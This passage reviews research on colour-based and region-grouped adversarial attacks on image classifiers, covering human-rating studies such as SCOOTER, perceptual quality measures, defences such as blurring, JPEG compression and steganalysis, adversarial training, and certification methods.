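| Images | Technical | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.03 | 4.46 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 4.92 | 4.33 |
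| ReColorAdv | 4.89 | 4.12 |
| cAdv | 4.72 | 4.22 |
| ColorFool | 4.92 | 4.44 |
| ACE | 5.01 | 4.33 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.94 | 4.36 |

Natural Color Fool's images scored less than 0.1 below the unmodified ones on both scales, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't harm perceptual quality. But quality differs from all three meanings of "natural". An altered picture can look better than the original, which is why people use photo filters, and a dull, badly lit photograph can be genuine.

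They also describe visible flaws in the attacks. Hue and saturation shifts tend to distort the colours of the whole picture, cAdv produces local patches of odd colour, and ACE sometimes loses detail, for example in plants. ReColorAdv can look wrong where colours change gradually, as in clouds, where false edges would be easiest to see. They say of their own attack only that it preserves the details of the images and that its final adjustment step has almost no effect on human perception. Their evidence for the second claim is their own comparison of example pictures.

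### People rating colour attacks

*SCOOTER* tested such claims with 346 people. According to its review of earlier work, Hosseini and Poovendran didn't evaluate image quality for their hue and saturation shifts, and Shamsabadi and colleagues used only automated measures for ColorFool. Bhattad and colleagues used human raters for cAdv, but *SCOOTER* found that earlier studies with human raters typically left out safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

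The team tested six attacks. Three use diffusion models, which generate images, and the other three change colours. Of the colour attacks, the team tested one that shifts hue and saturation with 74 participants, and cAdv and Natural Color Fool with 61 each. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time in random order, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants spent about six seconds on each image. They saw different photographs from one another and didn't compare attacked images with their originals.

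Before starting, participants had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these training images by hand so that participants wouldn't learn the marks of a particular attack. The main task included six more images as attention checks, three with obvious damage and three with written instructions to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. For the hue and saturation study, they invited 128 people and kept 74.

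The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixelwise changes of up to 4 levels. Participants rated only the images that succeeded:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating of attacked images | Mean rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

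These means imply a minimum for how often people spotted the changes. A mean of −1.69 requires at least 84% of ratings to be negative, even if everyone who noticed something chose −2 and everyone else chose 0. The minimum is 83% for cAdv and 53% for hue and saturation shifts. By similar reasoning, people wrongly rated real photographs as modified at most 36% of the time.

The researchers also used an equivalence test, which required them to choose a margin in advance and show that the gap in ratings between attacked and real images lay within it. An ordinary significance test can't establish equivalence, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the study was too small. They chose a margin of 0.2 points, about as much as the average rating of real photographs varied between random groups of 50 participants. All six attacks failed the test. The three colour attacks had gaps at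 least ten times the margin, and even the most convincing diffusion attack had a gap of 1.1 points.

The study made it hard for attackers' images to pass as unmodified. It was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?" on the recruitment site, and participants were instructed to count unusual colouring, photo filters and black-and-white conversion as modifications. Someone scrolling past the same picture might not suspect anything. Peng and colleagues would presumably accept a black-and-white photograph as natural, so a rating of "definitely modified" doesn't mean an image fails their looser standard.

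The test also made the attacks harder, because the team used a robustly trained ResNet-50 and selected photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. Fooling it probably took larger colour changes than the original papers needed, as the researchers suggest.

The ranking of the three attacks should be read cautiously because it may reflect more than the kind of colour change. People saw hue and saturation shifts on only the 14% of photographs where that attack worked, which were presumably the easiest to attack. Natural Color Fool worked on 92%, including many harder cases. It also keeps the most damaging recolouring, whereas the hue and saturation attack stops at its first success. Comparing the three attacks on photographs where all of them succeeded, and stopping each at its first success, would show how much of the difference comes from the kind of colour change.

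*SCOOTER* included no pixelwise attack among its main six, so it can't show whether people find images more natural when pixels are changed in groups rather than individually. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, pixelwise noise needed a budget of 16 levels to transfer about as well as colour curves, and alert viewers might have spotted that noise as often as the colour changes.

### Where people and automated measures disagree

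Natural Color Fool scored well on the automated measure NIMA, but people gave its images the lowest ratings in *SCOOTER*. *SCOOTER* also compared the human ratings with several other automated measures and found more disagreements.

One group of measures compares whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of network features in the attacked images with those in the real ones, and a lower number means a closer match. It was 147 for Natural Color Fool, 548 for cAdv and 1,329 for hue and saturation shifts. People's judgments put the three attacks in the opposite order. When the researchers combined eight measures into one score, Natural Color Fool again came first of the six attacks.

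Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the number of images each attack contributed. The hue and saturation collection contained only about 420 successful images, which the researchers compared with all 2,966 real photographs. Even the unmodified originals of those 420 images would be some distance from the full set, because many kinds of object would be missing. Except for cAdv, the six attacks rank in the same order by Fréchet distance as by success rate. A useful baseline would be the distance between the full set and the unmodified originals of each attack's successful images.

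The team avoided this problem in a second analysis by comparing each attacked image with its own original. They tested 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, and calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking of the images and people's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Attack | Best measure | Correlation | Worst measure | Correlation |
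|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | TOPIQ | 0.46 | SSIM | 0.07 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 | VIF | −0.09 |
| Natural Color Fool | PSNR | 0.15 | WaDIQaM | 0.03 |

SSIM did worst on the simplest tied colour change, possibly because common versions of it use only the brightness of each pixel and can miss a change from red to green almost entirely. LPIPS wasn't the best measure for any of the six attacks. For Natural Color Fool, the best measure was PSNR, which is the average squared change to the pixels on another scale. The measures designed to match human vision were meant to replace this kind of pixel distance.

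Low correlations are partly to be expected, because SSIM and LPIPS estimate how far an image is from its original, which the participants weren't asked to judge. A red car changed to blue is far from its original but may still look genuine.

Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations. Natural Color Fool's 3,050 ratings covered 1,839 images, fewer than two per image, while each hue and saturation image received almost nine. That could explain part of the difference between the correlations of 0.15 and 0.46, but not all of it, since one of the diffusion attacks had about ten ratings per image and its best correlation was only 0.10.

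GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, came closer to people's opinion of the colour attacks. It had the advantage of answering the same question as the participants, with instructions based on theirs, and it rated each image alone. Its mean ratings were −0.91 for hue and saturation shifts, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for Natural Color Fool, in the same order as people's. It was much less reliable on the most convincing diffusion attack, where it gave only 29% of the images a negative rating.

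The ratings are also relevant to whether an image must look worse to transfer better. The researchers tried every attacked image on four other networks and counted how many it fooled. For the three colour attacks, the correlation between this count and people's ratings was between −0.03 and 0.08. But most images fooled none of the four networks, and most ratings of cAdv and Natural Color Fool were near the bottom of the scale. With so little variation in the counts and ratings, these correlations could easily have missed a real trade-off.

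### Groups defined by region and intensity

None of these human studies rated images made with SPA's groups. The closest evidence comes from studies of hue and saturation shifts and of Natural Color Fool, both of which apply one colour map to the whole picture. But their visible faults are likely to differ from SPA's. Both can give familiar objects colours they never have, while SPA's budget of 20 levels rules out most such changes. SPA can create false edges in smooth areas, which Natural Color Fool avoids because its colour map is very smooth.

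*SCOOTER*'s rating task could be adapted to SPA, even on CIFAR-10's small, blurry images. Raters judge whether an attacked image looks like the others in its dataset, so the blur would count equally against attacked and unattacked images. Comparing SPA with PGD would need PGD images at budgets of both 8 and 20 levels.

Participants should also name the object in each image. *SCOOTER* didn't ask them to, although its definition of an adversarial example requires people to give the changed image the same label as the original. Naming the object matters most for SPA on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, because if people also misread some of those digits, not all of the network's errors would be real mistakes.

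## Tests against defended models

A defender who doesn't want to retrain a network can process each image before classifying it, for example by blurring, shrinking or compressing it. This weakens pixelwise noise far more than it weakens a change that is constant over a region. Grouping pixels by region therefore helps an attack withstand this kind of defense, even without a larger perturbation budget.

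### Blurring and compression

Average pooling replaces pixel values with the mean of a small window. If an attacker moves each value in a 5 by 5 window up or down by 16 levels at random, most of the changes cancel, and the average change is typically about 3.2 levels. If the attacker moves all 25 values up by 16, the average change is still 16. Windows that cross the border of a region fall in between, but in a square region 20 pixels wide, 64% of the windows lie entirely inside.

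JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. The steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 16 for a block's average and around 100 for the finest patterns. A uniform shift of 16 levels changes only the average, by 128 units or eight steps, so it survives. Random changes of 16 levels spread over all 64 patterns at about 16 units each. Rounding usually removes the changes to the fine patterns, but some of the changes to the coarse ones survive.

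Dong and colleagues based their superpixel attack on this difference. They divide the image with SLIC and merge neighbouring superpixels that look alike. A class activation map, converted to zeros and ones, marks the salient object. The attack then optimises one number per superpixel. In each round, it assigns each number to all the pixels in its superpixel, removes the perturbation outside the object, scales the rest to the chosen size and adds it to the image.

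The attack perturbs only the object because noise there was more effective at fooling the classifier than noise in the background. Objects also tend to have more texture, which hides changes better.

They also tried computing ordinary pixel gradients and taking the average or maximum in each superpixel, but this worked less well than differentiating with respect to the list of shared numbers. The result for the average is a little surprising because, masking and scaling aside, the gradient for a shared number is the sum of its pixels' gradients, which differs from the average only in giving large superpixels more weight. An attack that used only the signs of the gradients would take the same steps with the sum as with the average.

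The superpixel attack was weaker than the pixelwise version on ImageNet when each took a single gradient step. With several steps, both fooled the white-box network almost every time. The superpixel attack did better in most black-box tests.

The tests against image processing used 2,000 photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly after processing, so any error came from the attack. With a perturbation size of 16 and a pooling window 5 pixels wide, Dong and colleagues measured a success rate of 79.82% for the superpixel attack and 30.38% for the pixelwise one. Pooling lowered the pixelwise attack's success rate by about 70 percentage points and the superpixel attack's by about 20. The superpixel versions also succeeded more often than the pixelwise ones at perturbation sizes of 4, 8 and 16 when the defender shrank images by a factor of up to three and enlarged them again.

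Under JPEG compression, the pixelwise attack weakened quickly as quality fell from 95, while the superpixel attack remained effective until quality dropped below about 25. Both then weakened sharply, though the superpixel attack remained stronger. JPEG's rounding may explain this decline. At quality 5, even a block's average brightness can change only in steps of 20 levels, so a uniform shift of 16 may disappear or grow.

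Both attacks used the same perturbation size, so this comparison is fairer than the one between SPA at 20 levels and PGD at 8. But the 79.82% result comes from using the superpixels and the mask together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The pixelwise attack also didn't account for the pooling. An attacker who knows about the pooling can compute gradients through it to favour changes that survive it, which might narrow the 49-point gap.

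The result doesn't necessarily apply to SPA either. Blurring would remove much of the change where SPA raises one intensity band and lowers the next, so SPA benefits only where it happens to shift adjacent bands in the same direction.

### Detecting the changes

A defender can try to detect a perturbation instead of removing it. One way is steganalysis, a set of statistical methods for finding messages hidden in image files. It works on adversarial images because pixelwise noise, like a hidden message, disturbs the normal relationship between neighbouring pixels.

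When an attack moves each pixel value up or down at random, half of all neighbouring pairs move in opposite directions. If the changes are constant over squares 20 pixels wide, only one horizontal pair in 20 crosses a border, and half of those move in opposite directions, so the attack disturbs 2.5% of horizontal pairs instead of 50%.

Dong and colleagues found that steganalysis detected the superpixel images much less often than the pixelwise ones at every perturbation size they tried. Merging similar superpixels lowered detection further. It also removes some of the seams that SLIC creates in a clear sky. However, a detector trained to detect faint steps along superpixel borders might do better than one designed for scattered noise.

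### Why training on one kind of change leaves others open

Pixelwise and tied changes can affect a network very differently. Suppose three pixels in a group have gradients of 3, −1 and −2, which add up to zero. A small tied change then has no effect on the loss, but a pixelwise change raises it by 6 for each level of budget. Training on tied changes can therefore succeed by balancing the gradients within each group, without shrinking any of them.

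Training a model on pixelwise perturbations reduces the gradient at each pixel, which also limits the sum of the gradients over a group. This gives some protection against attacks that change grouped pixels together, but such an attack can exceed the range covered in training if it has a larger perturbation budget.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured both effects in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained each ResNet-50 network on one kind of attack and tested it on several. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is the percentage of images on which the network resists all five attacks: the three shown, one that alters JPEG coefficients and one that slightly warps the picture.

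| Training | No attack | Pixelwise, L-infinity | Pixelwise, L2 | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Pixelwise, L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Pixelwise, L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| A random attack each time | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

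The network trained on ReColorAdv resisted colour maps well and lost no accuracy on unmodified images, but it had almost no resistance to pixelwise noise. One would expect this if training had balanced the gradients instead of shrinking them, but nobody measured the gradients. Training on pixelwise noise gave partial protection against colour maps.

### Training on perceptual distance

The last row of the table shows perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed as a way to cover many kinds of change at once. It limits the LPIPS distance between the original and changed images instead of a norm of the pixel changes. The training attack looks for an image that maximises

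attack loss − λ · max(0, distance − ε),

where ε is the permitted distance and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. An image within the limit incurs no penalty. The changes may be pixelwise, tied or anything else.

LPIPS suits this purpose because attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances, while their L2 and L-infinity norms vary widely. A norm limit loose enough to allow recolouring would also allow very strong pixelwise noise, and a network trained on that noise would perform badly.

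Without training on any of the five attacks, the perceptually trained network resisted all of them on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10, one version was more accurate against ReColorAdv than a network trained specifically on that attack, at 71.0% compared with 65.0%. On ImageNet-100, the ReColorAdv-trained network was 24 points better. Perceptual training is also vulnerable to the strongest attack limited by LPIPS distance, which cut the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 2.4%.

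These figures also allow a comparison of colour maps and pixelwise noise at about equal visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues set the ImageNet-100 limits by showing people recruited online two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asking whether the images were the same. The limits in the table made the attacks about equally easy to spot. Against the perceptually trained network, ReColorAdv left 45.1% accuracy, L-infinity noise left 45.0% and L2 noise left 37.7%. Colour maps therefore had no advantage over pixelwise changes on a network that had trained on neither. On the L2-trained network, colour maps were stronger than L2 noise, leaving 31.2% accuracy compared with 41.0%.

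The comparison slightly favours pixelwise attacks, because their results come from AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks, while ReColorAdv is a single attack. The visibility test is also stricter than Peng and colleagues' naturalness standard.

The study found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and people's judgments, far higher than any in *SCOOTER*. The two studies used different questions and calculations. Laidlaw and colleagues compared averages for 21 combinations of attack and strength, which removes most of the variation between individual images and raters. LPIPS can therefore be a good guide to how visible a type of attack is, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular image looks genuine.

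### Attacks held back for testing

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training. The version it tests most fully has six attacks: sparse pixel changes, warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. None is a colour map, but fog varies gradually across a picture, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

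For each attack, the benchmark adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divides the sum by the best total that training on that same attack has achieved. The result is expressed as a percentage, so if the network's accuracies add up to 200 points and the best total is 400, the score is 50. The benchmark score is the average over the six attacks.

An ordinary network scored 14.0, and the best network trained on L2 noise scored 50.7. Training on L2 noise helped substantially against every attack except fog, possibly because it doesn't cover large changes that neighbouring pixels share, though fog also obscures part of the picture. Training on L2 and L-infinity noise together took twice the computation but scored only 50.9.

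Training with a larger L-infinity budget could lower the benchmark score. As the budget rose from 4 levels to 32, the benchmark score fell from 42.3 to 31.8, although the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Peng and colleagues' networks, trained with PGD at 20 and 22 levels, may have been weakened in the same way, so a tied attack that defeats them wouldn't necessarily defeat the strongest available defence. Kang and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks.

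Recent results still show that protection depends heavily on the changes used in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on pictures overlaid with coloured masks. The networks handled new mask shapes, but all of them did worse on a colour scheme they hadn't been trained on. Varying both the masks and the colours in training helped most, giving an 18% lead over the other networks when every aspect of the masks was new.

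Pixelwise training may also make a network more sensitive to colour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test on traffic-sign photographs that gradually lose their colour. The fading applies one colour map to the whole picture, though it isn't an attack. The accuracy of a PGD-trained classifier fell by up to 20%, twice the drop for an ordinary one. Classifiers trained with a model of the colour loss lost little accuracy, even though their training included only mild cases.

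In robotics, *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tests a defence called ChromaGuard against an attacker who shines a spotlight on the scene. The target is a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. ChromaGuard varies value, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely during training but keeps hue fixed, because the robot has to pick up objects of a particular colour. The model trained with ChromaGuard completed 88.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 45.0% when value and saturation varied over narrower ranges and 60.0% when value was fixed.

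Wide variation probably works here, as random colour shifts did for VGG16, because the attacker has only a few numbers to vary. SPA has 765, so training would have to cover far more combinations. *TaFD* (2026) proposes another defence against mixed threats, based on separating an image's frequencies.

### Proving that no tied change works

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Certification proves that no change within a stated limit alters the network's answer for a given image.

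When a tied attack has few groups, the defender can check every possible change. If the attack shifts each of the three colour channels by a whole number of levels, up to 20 in either direction, there are 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 versions of a picture. A modern computer can classify them all quickly, and if every label is correct, this proves that the attack can't succeed on that picture. Six groups give about 4.75 billion versions, and SPA's 765 groups give far too many to check.

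Larger tables need bounds instead of enumeration. Once the groups are fixed, the changed image is

x + Mη,

where η is the table of changes written as a list, and M is a grid of zeros and ones that copies each entry to the pixels in its group. If the network's first layer computes Wx + b, then on the changed image it computes

(WM)η + (Wx + b).

This is an ordinary first layer with η as its input. On CIFAR-10, the verifier has to check a box with 765 dimensions instead of 3,072, and each dimension ranges from −20 to 20.

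Merging M into the first layer can give a verifier tighter bounds. Suppose a unit's weights equal the gradients in the earlier six-pixel example. Changing each pixel separately by up to d could move the unit's output by up to 10d, but a tied change can move it by only 6d. A verifier that computed each pixel's range and ignored the grouping would get 10d and might fail to prove something true. Certifying a model against SPA at its usual budget of 20 could still be harder than certifying it against pixelwise changes of 8, because the limits are 120 and 80 respectively.

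The verifier then carries these ranges through the remaining layers. The ranges usually become too wide, because each step ignores some of the links between units. Cutting the box into smaller boxes narrows them. With three channel shifts, cutting each side into eight pieces gives 512 boxes, which is manageable. With SPA's 765 entries, just halving each side gives 2⁷⁶⁵ boxes, so a verifier has to choose carefully which sides to cut.

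The same method covers some other changes that are linear in their parameters for a given picture. A brightness change adds one number to every value, and a contrast change multiplies each value's distance from a fixed grey by one number. The colour curves in ACE and AdvCF are also linear, with 64 parameters per channel. Hue shifts are not linear, and neither are maps in CIELUV or CIELAB after conversion back to red, green and blue.

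### Why L2 certificates miss large tied changes

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for large networks, but they limit the L2 size of the change. If a label wins a share p of the noisy copies, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution lies. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

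Peng and colleagues used noise of 64 levels on CIFAR-10, about 0.25 of the range. At p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58. Defenders must estimate p from samples, which limits the radius they can certify. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. This gives a radius of 3.81σ, or about 0.96.

A shift of 20 levels on all 3,072 values has an L2 size of (20/255) · √3,072, or 4.35. The next table shows how much noise the defender would need to certify such changes with 100,000 copies in perfect agreement:

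| Change to every value | L2 size | Minimum noise, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels, CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 116 |
| 20 levels, CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 291 |
| 20 levels, colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 30.4 | 2,036 |

To certify robustness to the 20-level shift on CIFAR-10, the noise would have to be stronger than the difference between black and white. With noise of 64 levels, the certificate can't cover a uniform shift of more than about 4 levels. SPA's success against smoothed networks therefore doesn't contradict any certificate, and neither does PGD's when it changes most values by its full budget of 8.

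A defender who expects tied changes can use tied noise instead, adding one random number to all the pixels in each group. The certificate then limits the L2 size of the table. Three channel shifts of 20 levels have a size of 0.136, so with noise of 64 levels a label needs to win 71% of the noisy copies. The same noise can cover at most 148 groups at 20 levels each, so it can't certify SPA's table of 765.

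Tied noise also requires the defender to know the groups. Colour channels and fixed tiles are the same in every picture, but intensity bands and superpixels depend on the original image, so a defender who receives only the attacked version may group its pixels differently. The box method avoids this problem when researchers test a network on images they already have, because they can compute the groups before any attack.
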